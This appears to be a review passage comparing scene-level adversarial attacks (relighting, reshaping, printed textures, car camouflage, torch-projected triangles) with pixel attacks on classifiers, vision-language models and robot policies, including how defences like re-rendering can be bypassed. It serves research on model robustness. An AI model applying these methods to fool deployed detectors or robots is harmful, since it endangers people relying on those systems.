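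| Study | What the limit or penalty applies to | Result of the restricted attack | Best pixel attack on the same pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, ResNet-34 | Pixels, up to 18 levels | 3% to 95% success | 99.6% success |
| Joshi and colleagues | Pixels, up to about 222 levels | about 99% success | 100% success |
| Liu, Tao and colleagues | Lighting coefficients and surface points | more successes than random changes | none |
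| Xiao and colleagues | Roughness of the change | 98.6% to 100% success | none |
| Liu, Ruan and colleagues | Range of each light, perceptual distance | accuracy down by 14 to 51 points | none |
| Yang and colleagues | Similarity in a CLIP model | accuracy on questions down by 16 to 28 points | none |

In both studies that ran a strong pixel attack, it succeeded more often than the scene-parameter attack. The gap was much smaller in the study with the larger budget, though the two studies also attacked different models in different ways. Some narrowing is inevitable, because once the pixel attack succeeds every time, a larger budget can help only the scene-parameter attack. If both reach 100%, the budget was large enough for both, but they may still need very different amounts of change.

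If the limit applies to changes in lamps or surfaces, scene attacks and pixel attacks cannot be ranked, because a pixel attack changes neither.

Comparing attacks by how natural their images look to people would avoid both problems. On a single digital image, the pixel attack would probably still do better, since it succeeds with changes too small to see, while the strongest relighting attack lost 1.5 points of naturalness. The ranking could change if the attacker had no access to the image file, or if something between the scene and the classifier removed tiny pixel changes.

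### When the correct answer changes too

When changes are capped at 18 levels, the original label is nearly always still correct. Larger changes can make the object unrecognizable, so someone has to check that the label still applies. For example, if an attacker switches off the lamp, a person looking at the black picture can't name the mug either, so the result isn't an adversarial example.

In the face experiment, Joshi and colleagues took the sensible precaution of never changing the attribute that the classifier was supposed to recognise. But they note that facial attributes can't be separated perfectly, so a network that redraws a nose may make the whole face look more masculine or feminine. Changing the nose alone cut accuracy to 14%. If people would also have changed their answer for some of those faces, the classifier made no mistake on them.

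Such cases can lower a success rate considerably. OpenCLIP labelled 291 of the 300 photographs correctly before the relighting attack and 138 after it, a fall of 153. If people could no longer recognise the object in 30 of those 153 (an invented figure), the attack would have 123 real successes, and its success rate would drop from 53% to 42%.

Xiao and colleagues showed people images of their altered objects for two seconds each and asked them to choose between the true class and the class the attack had aimed for. The 49 participants chose correctly in 99.29% of 3,820 trials. This is good evidence that the true labels still applied, although choosing between "aeroplane" and "bicycle" is easy even when the aeroplane looks odd. It doesn't show that the changes were unnoticeable, because the researchers didn't ask whether anything looked wrong.

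Questions and captions need more care than object labels, because light can be part of the answer. If an attack relights a white mug in deep orange, "What colour is the mug?" may no longer have a clear answer. If it turns a sunny street into a dim one, a caption that correctly mentions the evening will score lower because it is compared with captions people wrote for the original photograph. To separate errors from correct answers about a changed scene, people would have to answer the questions and write the captions again from the relit photographs.

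## Which attacks keep working from other views and in the real world?

An attacker who can't edit the image file has to put the adversarial pattern on the object and let a camera photograph it. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach back to Kurakin and colleagues, who printed adversarial images and photographed the prints. Every step between the print and the stored picture alters the pattern, and fine patterns degrade the most.

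### From the print to the picture

In 2019, the pixel attack on ResNet-34 changed colour values by about three quarters of a brightness level on average. Suppose an attacker prints such a pattern on a wrap for the mug, and each printed cell fills exactly one pixel when the camera is in its original position.

A printer mixes a few inks, so some colours come out several levels away from those in the file. An error that affects the whole mug equally does little harm to the attack, because the differences between cells remain. But ink also spreads into neighbouring cells and blurs those differences, and few printers can reliably reproduce a difference of less than one level.

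When the camera moves to twice the distance, each pixel covers a block of 2 × 2 cells and records their average. If the changes to the cells are independent and have a typical size a, the average change over k × k cells has a typical size of a / k. A change of 0.75 levels therefore shrinks to 0.375 levels at twice the distance and to 0.15 at five times. The camera stores only whole levels, so rounding removes much of what remains. Dimming the lamp changes neighbouring cells in the same way, so averaging them doesn't weaken that change.

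A sideways shift can do as much damage as distance. The attack chose the sign of each change to match the slope at one particular pixel. In the earlier linear example, 602,112 well-chosen changes of one level moved the score by about 24. If a shift makes each sign right or wrong by chance, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical movement is

ε × m × √n ≈ 0.03

Real networks respond similarly to a pattern and a slightly shifted copy of it, so they would lose less than this.

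Turning the mug makes the pattern look narrower. A patch turned 60 degrees away from the camera looks half as wide, so two cells share each pixel. Other parts of the pattern disappear round the side, and parts the attack didn't account for come into view.

Lighting multiplies the surface's albedo. Two cells that differ by 0.02 in albedo differ by 0.02 in the picture under a lamp of strength 1, and by 0.01 under a lamp of strength 0.5. Under an orange lamp that emits little blue light, the blue part of the pattern nearly vanishes.

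The lens blurs the image, the sensor adds random noise to each pixel, and compression tends to discard fine detail first. When the texture's cells are smaller than the pixels, the camera can also record a false coarse pattern, called aliasing. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that aliasing and lost detail can make a noisy texture fail completely, and that physical attacks therefore need smooth patterns.

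Together, these effects remove much of the freedom that made pixel attacks so strong. If the mug fills a 448 × 448 picture, it covers about 90 × 90 pixels at five times the distance. The camera then records about 24,000 colour values from it, roughly as many as there are numbers in the lighting panorama, instead of 602,112.

### Averaging over conditions during the search

The standard remedy is called Expectation over Transformation. Instead of attacking one picture, the attacker looks for the texture T that does best on average over many conditions c:

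choose T to minimise the average over c of L(T, c)

Each c is a combination of camera distance, height, direction and lighting, and L measures how well the model still recognises the object. The program picks some conditions at random, renders the texture under them, computes the slopes and adjusts the texture slightly. It repeats this thousands of times. Adjustments that help from one view and hurt from another cancel out, while those that help from most views add up.

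Making an attack work from many views means giving up some of its strength from the original view. As an invented example, if pattern A lowers the "mug" score by 10 from the original view and has no effect from nine others, while pattern B lowers it by 3 from all ten, then A is much stronger from the original view. But A's average effect is 1 and B's is 3, so averaging favours B.

Some attackers also rule out fine patterns directly. Liu, Wang and colleagues add a penalty on differences between neighbouring points of the texture:

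Σ √( (T(i+1, j) − T(i, j))² + (T(i, j+1) − T(i, j))² )

The texture has 512 × 512 points. If d is the difference between light and dark, the penalty is about 370,000 × d for a checkerboard with squares one point wide, but only 512 × d for a texture split into one light half and one dark half.

In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues get a similar effect by choosing colours only at the corners of the object's mesh and blending them in between. The textures stayed almost as effective under digital changes that simulated some of the ways a camera degrades an image. The simulated robot failed at 88.1% of its tasks without these changes, and at 86.6% to 87.3% with JPEG compression, added noise, blur or fewer colour levels.

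A good average can hide conditions in which the attack always fails. *R-PGA*, a method for painting cars so that detectors miss them, reports that three earlier camouflages made with averaging all failed from similar angles. It therefore keeps a difficulty score s for each group of conditions, a running average of how well the detector still recognises the car there. The search then draws group i with probability

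exp(sᵢ / τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ / τ)

*R-PGA* sets τ to 1, so a group whose score is higher by 1 comes up about 2.7 times as often. Every score starts at 10 so that the search visits all groups early. If the scores later settle to confidences between 0 and 1, the hardest group can come up at most about 2.7 times as often as the easiest, which is a fairly mild preference.

The team measured the benefit in simulation using average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more of the cars and raises fewer false alarms. Across six detectors, the average was 0.613 for an unpainted car, 0.097 for camouflage made without the difficulty scores, and 0.068 for camouflage made with them.

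An attack on a robot also has to keep working over time, because a single task can last hundreds of frames. Chen, Huang and colleagues optimised a texture with equal weight on every moment, and it made the robot fail 82.1% of the time. Giving more weight to moments when the scene changes quickly, such as the grasp, raised the failure rate to 88.1%.

### Lighting and shape from new viewpoints

In 2018, Liu, Tao and colleagues tested whether attacks on scene parameters carry over to new views without averaging, as they might, since every camera in the room can see a change to the scene. The results were mixed, and the tests were only in simulation.

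They first tested whether the attacks carried over to other networks. They made 5,000 adversarial examples against a ResNet and gave them to four networks not used in the search. The table shows how often each network was wrong.

| What the attacker changed | AlexNet | VGG | SqueezeNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 81.2% | 65.0% | 78.6% | 43.5% |
| Shape | 70.3% | 58.9% | 71.1% | 40.1% |

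Both attacks transferred well, and the lighting attack did slightly better on every network. Some of these errors may not be caused by the attacks, since the comparison doesn't include the networks' error rates on the unaltered objects. That could matter most for AlexNet and SqueezeNet, the weaker classifiers.

To test whether attacks work from other viewpoints, the team picked 500 views of a shape, all of which the classifier labelled correctly. They optimised the light or the shape on one or five of these views, summing the errors across views, then counted how many views the classifier mislabelled as a result.

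| Views used in the search | Lighting | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 64.2% | 3.6% |

Lighting optimised on five views fooled the classifier from 321 of the 500 test views, while shape optimised on five views fooled it from only 18. Liu, Tao and colleagues describe the test set as "all the views" in one place and "unseen views" in another, so it may include the five views used for optimisation. If it does, and the shape attack succeeded on all five, then it worked on only 13 of the other 495 views, or 2.6%.

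Attacking scene parameters does not guarantee that an attack will keep working from other views. The shape attack slightly moved more than 10,000 mesh corners, which is close to adding a fine pixel pattern to the surface. From a new angle, the tilted triangles land on different pixels, and many are out of sight. The lighting attack changed a few broad patterns that reach every side of the object. It's unclear how much this explains the difference in robustness, because the two attacks may also have changed the images by different amounts, and a strange enough light could make an object hard to recognise from any angle.

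Shape changes can have different effects from different directions. Liu, Tao and colleagues reshaped a 3D model of a jaguar so that the classifier labelled it a cat from one view and a dog from another. The weak transfer between views contrasts with the strong transfer between networks, so an attack that works on unseen networks may not work from unseen angles.

### How much textures lose outside the file

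Texture can carry fine detail, so it can lose more than any other scene parameter between the design and the camera. Some of this loss occurs before printing. *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) describes a common practice in which researchers paste a flat patch over a green rectangle in a simulated picture and optimise it there. The scene's lighting doesn't affect the pasted patch. Once researchers put the patch into the simulator as a real surface, the lighting changes its colours and the attack can fail.

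Their software, UNDREAM, puts the current texture into the scene at every step. Unreal Engine, a program for making photorealistic games and films, renders the scene, and the attacked model processes the picture. Mitsuba, a differentiable renderer that holds a copy of the object and the camera position, then uses the slopes to update the texture for the next step.

Phute and colleagues tested this on DETR, an object detection network. When the texture could take any colour, classification accuracy fell from 100% to 9.5%. With a limit of 50 levels out of 255, it fell to 33.0%. They report in the text that the detection score dropped to 6.9%, but their table gives 14.3% and 15.8% for the two versions of the attack. All these results are simulated. The team gives no success rate for a pasted patch in the same scenes, so the results don't show how much the new procedure gained.

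The sphere example shows the viewpoint problem again. After the search, only the side facing the camera had changed noticeably, so a camera behind the sphere would record an almost unchanged surface.

*Tex3D* gives a better idea of how much a mismatch between renderers weakens an attack. It also combines two renderers, one for the simulated room and one that supplies gradients for the object, and copies the camera, the object's position and the lighting from the first to the second. When Chen, Huang and colleagues stopped copying the lighting, the robot's failure rate fell from 88.1% to 76.8%. When they stopped copying the object's position and the camera, it fell to 65.8%.

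The figures of 88.1% and below are for OpenVLA, one of the four robot models in the study. It failed 24.1% of its simulated tasks when the objects were untouched. Newer models were less vulnerable, but the textures still raised the failure rate of one, π0.5, from 2.8% to 69.3%. Textures made for OpenVLA but tried on π0.5 produced failure rates of only 27.8% to 36.5%.

Chen, Huang and colleagues also 3D-printed ordinary and adversarial versions of the objects and ran each task 100 times on a real robot arm with one camera. They placed the objects at various distances from the intended position and compared the textures with flat patches.

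| Attack | Simulated, with a changed view or object position | Real robot, with a changed object position |
|---|---|---|
| Texture round the object | 80.8% to 88.1% | 66.8% to 67.6% |
| Flat patch | as low as 63.4% | 40.8% to 50.8% |
| Flat patch with averaging | not given | 49.8% to 56.6% |

The texture stayed at least ten points ahead of the patch on the real robot, even when the patch benefited from averaging. But most of that lead had already appeared in simulation when the view changed. The texture lost roughly 13 to 21 points between simulation and the real robot, and the ordinary patch, which started lower, may have lost about as much.

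Some of the 67% may be ordinary failures, since robots sometimes drop objects even when there is no attack. Chen, Huang and colleagues discuss these figures without giving a comparable failure rate for unaltered objects on the real robot.

*R-PGA* makes a larger comparison, testing several camouflages both in simulation and in photographs. The method builds a model of a car from photographs. The attack changes only the paint colour and averages over varying conditions, including lighting.

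The simulated test used 4,320 pictures per camouflage, with six kinds of weather, four distances and views from all round the car. For the real-world test, the team printed each camouflage on stickers and put them on a 1:24 scale toy Audi. They took about 1,200 photographs per camouflage in strong, normal and low light, from 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres from a real car.

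The table compares the new camouflage with five earlier ones on YOLOv3, the detector the attack had full access to. It shows the detector's average precision, followed by the drop from its score on the unpainted car.

| Camouflage | Simulated | Fall | Photographed | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.525 | – | 0.913 | – |
| DTA | 0.346 | 34% | 0.833 | 9% |
| ACTIVE | 0.193 | 63% | 0.328 | 64% |
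| GCAC | 0.121 | 77% | 0.562 | 38% |
| GRAC | 0.152 | 71% | 0.627 | 31% |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.112 | 79% | 0.345 | 62% |
| R-PGA | 0.023 | 96% | 0.284 | 69% |

Simulation predicted the real-world ranking poorly. GCAC beat ACTIVE in the simulator but did far worse on the toy car, where ACTIVE lost none of its effect. The simulated scores for YOLOv3 call for caution because the team published them twice, and several are listed under different earlier methods in the two versions. The table above uses the more detailed version. R-PGA's scores are the same in both.

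The unpainted car was also much easier to detect in the photographs than in the simulator, which included fog, darkness and views from directly above. The percentages are therefore only a rough measure of how much printing and photographing weaken the attack.

A change in lighting can remove most of a camouflage's effect. GCAC cut YOLOv3's score by 74% in normal light but by only 11% in low light. R-PGA's camouflage was less affected, cutting the score by 80% in normal light, 67% in strong light and 60% in low light.

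The camouflage worked less well on newer detectors. In simulation, it left YOLOv3 almost unable to detect the car, but it lowered the score of DINO, a larger and more recent model, by only 17%, and that of GLIP, another newer model, by 28%. The search for the camouflage used neither DINO nor GLIP. *R-PGA* photographed the toy car only for tests on YOLOv3, so it is unknown how the other two would do on the photographs.

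### Light in a real room

An attack on lighting doesn't require printing anything, and a smooth change of light survives distance and blur. But the attacker has to produce the right light and aim it. Earlier attacks used projectors, laser beams, shadows and reflections, mostly against conventional networks and often to make them misread traffic signs.

The coloured triangle of light that Zhao and colleagues used falls between lighting and texture, because it has sharp edges and covers only a small region, like a sticker. A genetic algorithm chooses the nine numbers that define the triangle. It starts with 50 random triangles. In each of up to 200 rounds, it keeps the triangles that most confuse the model, then mixes and mutates them.

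In the digital test, the triangle reduced accuracy from 98% to 23% for Meta-CLIP and from 93% to 11% for OpenAI CLIP, a larger effect than on the two CLIP models mentioned earlier. Zhao and colleagues then gave the altered pictures to models that answer questions, without running a new search. The share of correct answers fell from 68% to 24% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 63% to 6% for one version of BLIP-2.

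The digital triangle can darken white glaze, which a real torch can't do. The program lays the colour over the photograph at half strength. If it blends colours in the usual way, a dark blue triangle lowers the glaze's red value from 240 to about 120.

For the physical test, Zhao and colleagues restricted the colours. They held coloured plastic sheets in front of the camera they would use, measured the colours it recorded, and started the search from those. They then cut the triangle out of paper using a protractor, fixed it and the plastic sheet in front of a torch, and shone the light onto real objects. A phone on a tripod filmed each scene for five to seven seconds.

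The light did cause errors on film. One model described a bowl on a shelf as "a coffee table with a built-in sink", and others mistook a backpack for a vase or a computer mouse for a remote control. Zhao and colleagues report the share of misclassified frames for individual videos, but give no overall success rate to compare with the digital results.

The ranking of the models also changed. OpenAI CLIP had been the easiest to fool digitally and EVA-CLIP the hardest, but in the videos EVA-CLIP was among the most affected and OpenAI CLIP among the least. There were only a few videos, so this could be chance, but it is another reason not to use digital scores to predict physical results.

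These videos show that a person can build the attack, but give little evidence of how robust it is. The search used frames of the same scene from the same fixed phone, and Zhao and colleagues describe no averaging over views or room lighting. In their digital tests, the triangle seldom worked when blended in at less than 30% strength. A torch adds relatively little light to a sunlit room, so the attack would probably weaken there too.

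### Comparing the losses on the same object

None of these studies measures, on the same objects, how much effectiveness a pattern attack and an attack on lighting, shape or material each lose between simulation and the real world. *Tex3D* comes closest because it follows two attacks from simulation to a real robot, but both change surface appearance. The photographs for *R-PGA* compare only camouflages, and Zhao and colleagues tested only lighting attacks in their photographs. None of the four recent studies tests an attack on gloss or other material parameters, even in simulation.

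A fair test could use one mug and one classifier. The attacker would design a printed wrap and a lamp setting, optimizing each for its average effect over the same camera positions. The tester would then photograph the plain mug, the wrapped mug and the relit mug from those positions and from new ones, and compare each photograph with its rendering. The plain mug is necessary because the classifier may misclassify some photographs of it even without an attack.

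The result would need to include each attack's success rate in both renderings and photographs. If the wrap fooled the classifier in 95% of the renderings and 60% of the photographs, and the lamp in 40% and 35%, the lamp's success rate would have fallen far less, but the wrap would still be the stronger attack.

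## Does protection against pixel attacks also cover changes to the scene?

Adversarial training can help a network withstand small pixel changes. Engineers repeatedly attack the training pictures as the network learns, and teach it the correct labels for the altered pictures. If this worked perfectly for some pixel budget, the network would also withstand every scene attack within that budget, since a pixel attacker could have produced the same image. But many ordinary scene changes exceed the budgets in common use.

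### How much of the scene fits in a pixel budget

Suppose a network keeps its answer whenever no colour value changes by more than 8 levels out of 255, a common limit in adversarial training. Dimming the lamp lowers every pixel's value in proportion, so the brightest pixel changes most. If the brightest patch of the mug has a value of 240, the guarantee covers dimming by at most 8/240, or 3.3%. Most cameras store brightness on a curved scale, which would raise this to about 7%, but a cloud passing the window can change the light by more than that.

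Moving the mug uses up the budget even faster. If the mug's white glaze is at level 240 and the dark wall behind it is at level 60, shifting the mug sideways by one pixel changes the pixels along its edge by 180 levels.

The attacks that Zeng and colleagues made with the gradient renderer changed no colour value by more than 18 levels, so a network that withstood every change up to that size would have defeated all of them. Withstanding changes of up to 8 levels would not have been enough, because the average material attack on ResNet-34 changed the picture as much as shifting every colour value by 8.1 levels. The largest change in a picture is at least as large as this kind of average, so at least one of those attacks exceeded 8 levels.

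Outside the budget the guarantee ends, but the network doesn't necessarily fail. In the earlier three-pixel example, the "mug" score had slopes of 0.2, −0.1 and −0.05. If brightness is counted in levels, the worst change of 8 levels per pixel lowers the score by 8 × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 2.8. A network that survives this must have a lead of more than 2.8. Dimming the lamp changes the first two pixels by some amount L and the third by L/5, and these effects partly cancel:

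L × (0.2 − 0.1 − 0.01) = 0.09 L

The lead therefore lasts until L reaches about 31 levels, nearly four times the budget. An attacker with many lamps could find a combination with less cancellation, which would lower this limit towards the guaranteed 8 levels.

### Networks trained on one attack and tested on others

Measurements on real networks show some protection beyond the training budget, but how much depends heavily on the kind of change. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports the accuracy of networks trained on one attack and tested on twelve. None of the twelve uses a 3D renderer, but two roughly resemble changes to a scene. ReColor shifts colours consistently across the picture, somewhat like a tinted lamp. StAdv bends the picture by moving pixels slightly, somewhat like a small change of shape or viewpoint.

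| Attack used in training | No attack | Capped pixel changes | ReColor | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped pixel changes | 85.5% | 51.0% | 56.3% | 6.3% |
| Pixel changes with a limited total size | 91.1% | 29.4% | 33.7% | 0.8% |
| StAdv | 87.1% | 0.1% | 5.7% | 56.2% |

Training against capped pixel changes seems to help against recolouring, since the network trained this way kept 56.3% accuracy under recolouring, compared with 5.7% for the network trained on bending. It gave almost no protection against bending, probably because bending moves edges, and a moved edge can change a pixel by far more than the cap.

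The table also shows how far real training falls short of the perfect case. The network trained with a pixel cap got only 51.0% of the pictures right under the attack it had trained on. If the attacker could use the most effective of the twelve attacks on each picture, the network's accuracy would be 1.3%.

Adding a penalty during training improved these results without showing the network any bent pictures. At the largest penalty weight tested, accuracy rose to 42.3% under StAdv and 70.0% under ReColor, so protection can spread from pixels to other kinds of change. However, accuracy fell to 40.6% under capped pixel changes and to 78.0% on untouched pictures.

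Defending against stickers requires different training. A sticker that covers 1% of the picture can change those pixels by any amount, so it can exceed a small limit on how much each pixel can change, even though the rest of the picture stays the same. Engineers can train against stickers by letting a simulated attacker place a small rectangle anywhere in the picture and fill it with any pattern. But a lamp changes pixels all over the object, so this set of attacks doesn't include it either.

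### Oranges under a projector

A more direct approach is to add rendered scene attacks to the training images. Liu, Tao and colleagues tried this with lighting attacks and tested the trained model on real photographs, which few studies of adversarial training had done.

Three versions of a 16-layer network were trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes. One version used only those photographs. Another also used 100 images rendered under random lighting, and the third used the photographs plus 100 images rendered under adversarial lighting. All three scored about 77% on the ordinary CIFAR-100 test, so the extra images did not noticeably lower the score.

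The team then took 500 photographs of oranges in a laboratory while a projector cast different patterns of light on them. Each accuracy is an average over five networks trained the same way.

| Training | Accuracy on the oranges |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 only | 4.6% |
| With random lighting added | 40.4% |
| With adversarial lighting added | 65.8% |

Random lighting brought a gain of about 36 percentage points, and choosing the lights adversarially added another 25. The search for damaging lights was therefore worthwhile here, but much of the benefit came from showing the network objects under unusual light.

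The baseline of 4.6% is very low, and lighting may not be the only reason. The laboratory photographs probably also differed from CIFAR-100 in background, sharpness and framing. Without an accuracy for the same oranges under plain light, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from resistance to lighting and how much from adaptation to this sort of picture. Because the test contains only oranges, it also can't show whether the network now answers "orange" too often. The unchanged CIFAR-100 score rules out a strong bias of that kind on ordinary photographs, but not on objects in a laboratory.

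The 65.8% accuracy was measured under varied projected patterns that weren't optimised against the networks. An attacker who searched for the worst pattern would presumably push it lower. None of the three versions was trained against pixel attacks, so the experiment doesn't show whether such training would have helped with the oranges.

### Retraining on new poses and shapes

Jain and colleagues replaced a random half of the training pictures with rendered attacks that changed an object's pose and shape, trained their networks for another 20 rounds, and then attacked them again. In a survey of 30 people, participants named the objects in the attack pictures correctly 98% of the time, but rated the pictures' realism at an average of only 6.35 out of 10.

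Retraining raised accuracy on the attack pictures made against the original VGG-16 from 48.5–65.7% to 90.7–95.9%. This is an easy test, because those pictures exploited weaknesses the network had before retraining. The table shows the harder test, in which the attacker creates new attacks against each retrained network. The three attacks adapt the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack to change the scene instead of the pixels.

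| Network | Attack used in retraining | FGSM | Gradient descent | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | none | 54.7% | 68.5% | 48.3% |
| VGG-16 | FGSM | 79.7% | 87.1% | 81.9% |
| VGG-16 | Gradient descent | 83.6% | 91.0% | 79.7% |
| VGG-16 | Carlini–Wagner | 88.4% | 91.8% | 87.9% |
| ResNet-50 | none | 46.8% | 61.2% | 69.7% |
| ResNet-50 | FGSM | 50.0% | 33.1% | 69.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Gradient descent | 77.1% | 56.9% | 86.2% |
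| ResNet-50 | Carlini–Wagner | 73.3% | 58.6% | 71.1% |

Retraining made VGG-16 more accurate against every attack, whichever attack it was retrained on. ResNet-50 improved in some cases, but its accuracy against gradient descent ended up below the original network's after all three kinds of retraining. The fall to 33.1% is too large to be chance, but the other two differences are small enough that they could be, since each retrained network was tested on only 232 pictures.

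(For the original ResNet-50, Jain and colleagues' own table of new attacks repeats the VGG-16 scores, apparently by mistake. The row here uses its scores on their full test set of 3,670 pictures.)

The attacks on ResNet-50 took pose steps three times as large as those on VGG-16. Gradient descent could turn the object by up to 3 radians, almost half a turn, which may be too wide for half a training set to cover. The same retrained ResNet-50 networks scored at least 89.1% on the old attack pictures, so that easier test did not reveal the problem.

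Jain and colleagues suggest that robustness may carry over from one attack method to another. The VGG-16 results support this, but all three methods change pose and shape through the same renderer. Protection therefore carried over to a different search algorithm, but the results don't show whether it would carry over to a different kind of scene change. They also don't show whether retraining protects against lighting changes, which had no effect on the networks even before retraining.

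They also don't show whether retraining needed an attack at all. On the original VGG-16, the widely spread sample poses did better than all three gradient attacks on Jain and colleagues' measure of how informative a training picture is. A network retrained on such poses would have been a useful comparison, as random lighting was in the orange experiment.

The attack pictures also worked on networks they hadn't been made for. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.7% to between 58.8% and 71.6% on pictures made against VGG-16. Engineers could save computing time by making training pictures against a small network and using them to train a large one. An attacker without access to the large network could also use pictures made against a small one to attack it.

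### Rendering the picture again

Pixel attacks mostly produce images that no small change to the scene could produce, and this suggests a defence that requires no retraining. Zeng and colleagues proposed it in 2019 and call the process "analysis-by-synthesis". The system would

1. estimate the normals, lighting and material of the scene from the incoming picture
2. render the estimated scene and compare the result with the incoming picture
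3. adjust the scene to reduce the difference, and repeat until it stops shrinking
4. discard the incoming picture and classify the final rendering.

The projection P from the section on rendering shows why this should work. For a linear classifier with weights w, the most efficient pixel attack subtracts some multiple c of w from the picture, which lowers the correct label's lead by c × ‖w‖². A good fit can follow only the part of this change that the renderer can produce, so the final rendering differs from the original by c × Pw. The lead then falls by only c × ‖Pw‖², and the share of the attack that survives is

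‖Pw‖² / ‖w‖²

The 2019 results allow a rough estimate of how much of a pixel attack survives re-rendering. For ResNet-34, the measured ratio of image changes, which stands in for ‖w‖ / ‖Pw‖, was about 5.7 for lighting and 1.8 for normals. About 3% of the attack would survive if the fit could vary only the lighting, and about 30% if it could vary only the normals. If an attack took the correct label's lead from 10 to −1, re-rendering would bring it back to about 9.7 in the first case and 6.7 in the second, so the model would choose the correct label again.

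Re-rendering removed most of the wrong labels in Zeng and colleagues' reverse test, but the search started from the true scene, and a defender has only the attacked picture.

Estimating a scene from one picture is difficult because different scenes can produce the same picture. A dark stripe on the mug could be a groove, a shadow or a line of paint. If the mug has a printed logo, the fit needs albedo to reproduce it, but albedo that can vary freely at every pixel will also reproduce the attacker's pattern. Restricting the albedo to a few flat colours would remove most of the pattern but would also spoil the logo. The defender therefore has to choose a scene model that can describe real objects without reproducing the attack.

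Classifiers may tolerate some loss of detail. Joshi and colleagues found that their face classifier correctly labelled many photographs even when redrawing had left severe flaws in them. But it only had to choose between two labels, and telling a cap from a helmet may depend on finer detail.

### Attacks that begin in the scene

If the attacker has moved the lamp, the camera records an image that a real scene produced. With a perfect renderer, the best fit is the altered scene itself:

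r(X̂) = r(X + ΔX)

The defender's estimated scene, X̂, renders to exactly the incoming picture, so the classifier makes the same mistake. Improving the renderer doesn't help, because a more accurate fit also preserves more of the attack. A poor fit might happen to break the attack, but only by distorting the picture.

Joshi and colleagues describe the same relationship for a defence called DefenseGAN. It replaces an incoming picture with a similar one made by an image-generating neural network, on the assumption that the generator can't reproduce a pixel attack. Their own attack exploits this assumption by searching the pictures a generator can produce for ones that fool the classifier.

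A defender could also change the estimated scene before rendering it, for instance by replacing the lamp with a standard one and turning the mug to a standard angle. This might remove attacks on lighting and pose, but it would leave a dent or an adversarial wrap in place because both are part of the mug. It would also work only if the fit had correctly separated the lighting from the mug's own color. If the fit had assigned an orange lamp's color to the glaze, the mug would stay orange under the standard lamp.

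### What an informed attacker could do

An attacker who knows about the fit can avoid patterns it will remove. They can instead search for lighting, normals and material that fool the classifier, render that scene, and write the result into the image file. The defence has no effect on this attack, just as it has none on any other scene attack.

In effect, re-rendering turns a pixel attacker into a scene attacker, so the success rates from 2019 suggest how much protection it could give. If the fit varied only the lighting, the attacker would succeed against ResNet-34 14.16% of the time, as the lighting attack did, or somewhat more often with a better search. If the fit varied normals, lighting and material together, the attacker would succeed 94.85% of the time, nearly as often as without the defence. The defence is strong only if the scene model allows little variation, but such a model describes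 fewer real objects.

An attacker can also target the fit itself. If a neural network makes the first estimate of the scene, small pixel changes can mislead that network too, and later adjustments may settle on a nearby but wrong scene. For example, a slight change in shading might make the fit produce a bump instead of a dent. The linear estimate above leaves out this possibility because it assumes that a small change in the picture causes only a small change in the fitted scene.

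Attacking the fit directly requires gradients through all its steps, which may be hard to compute, but an attacker can often approximate them instead. Joshi and colleagues note that earlier work had got past most existing defences this way. The simplest approximation here is to assume that re-rendering returns its input unchanged, which is nearly true when the fit is good. The attacker runs the real fit to see which label the classifier gives, but uses the classifier's gradients at the final rendering to decide how to change the input image.

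This slows an attack but doesn't make it impossible. If the fit takes 120 steps and the attack also takes 120, the attacker has to render 14,400 images for each picture. The defender has to render 120 images for every picture that arrives, attacked or not. Zeng and colleagues didn't test the defence against an attacker who knew about it, and there seems to be no well-known later test of this.

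## Does lower success make realistic 3D attacks a smaller threat?

A success rate is the chance that an attack works once someone tries it. The size of the threat also depends on how many people could carry out the attack, whether anyone would notice in time, and how much damage a wrong label does. Scene attacks could therefore be a bigger threat than pixel attacks even if they fail more often, and researchers have argued both for and against this view.

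### The case for a smaller threat

Attacks on lighting and material fail on most objects, and the ones that work need larger changes to the image. A moving camera makes these attacks even harder because it captures the object many times from different places.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) made this argument about stop signs in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They printed ordinary and adversarial signs on paper, photographed them from two distances and ran the object detector YOLO on the photographs. From half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the ordinary signs but only 29% of those made with the most effective attack. From 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the ordinary signs and 27% of the adversarial ones, so the attack had lost nearly all its effect.

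Lu and colleagues also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. In one drive, YOLO called an adversarial sign a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. They concluded that a car could still stop by taking a majority vote over its recent frames.

By their own figures, a detector may find only 28% of ordinary signs at a given distance, so the proposed majority vote would often miss untouched signs at that distance.

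Lu and colleagues left open whether someone could make an object that fools a network from most viewpoints. Researchers at OpenAI replied within five days, according to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*. OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) confirms that ordinary attacks are fragile, since enlarging an attacked picture of a cat by 0.2% spoiled the attack. But the researchers made a printed picture of a kitten that a network classified as a monitor or a desktop computer from a range of angles and distances.

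Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball for *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They chose the surface colours with Expectation over Transformation, including printing errors among the conditions it optimised over, and took 100 photographs of each object. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and got it right in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and got it right in 10. It labelled ordinary prints of both objects correctly every time.

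A majority vote would still have misclassified the turtle. By December 2017, Lu and two of his three co-authors had themselves built physical objects that fooled two detectors, although the attacks needed large changes (*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). These results refute the general claim that a moving camera makes attacks harmless. They don't show that lighting attacks still work when the camera moves, because the turtle and the baseball were texture attacks.

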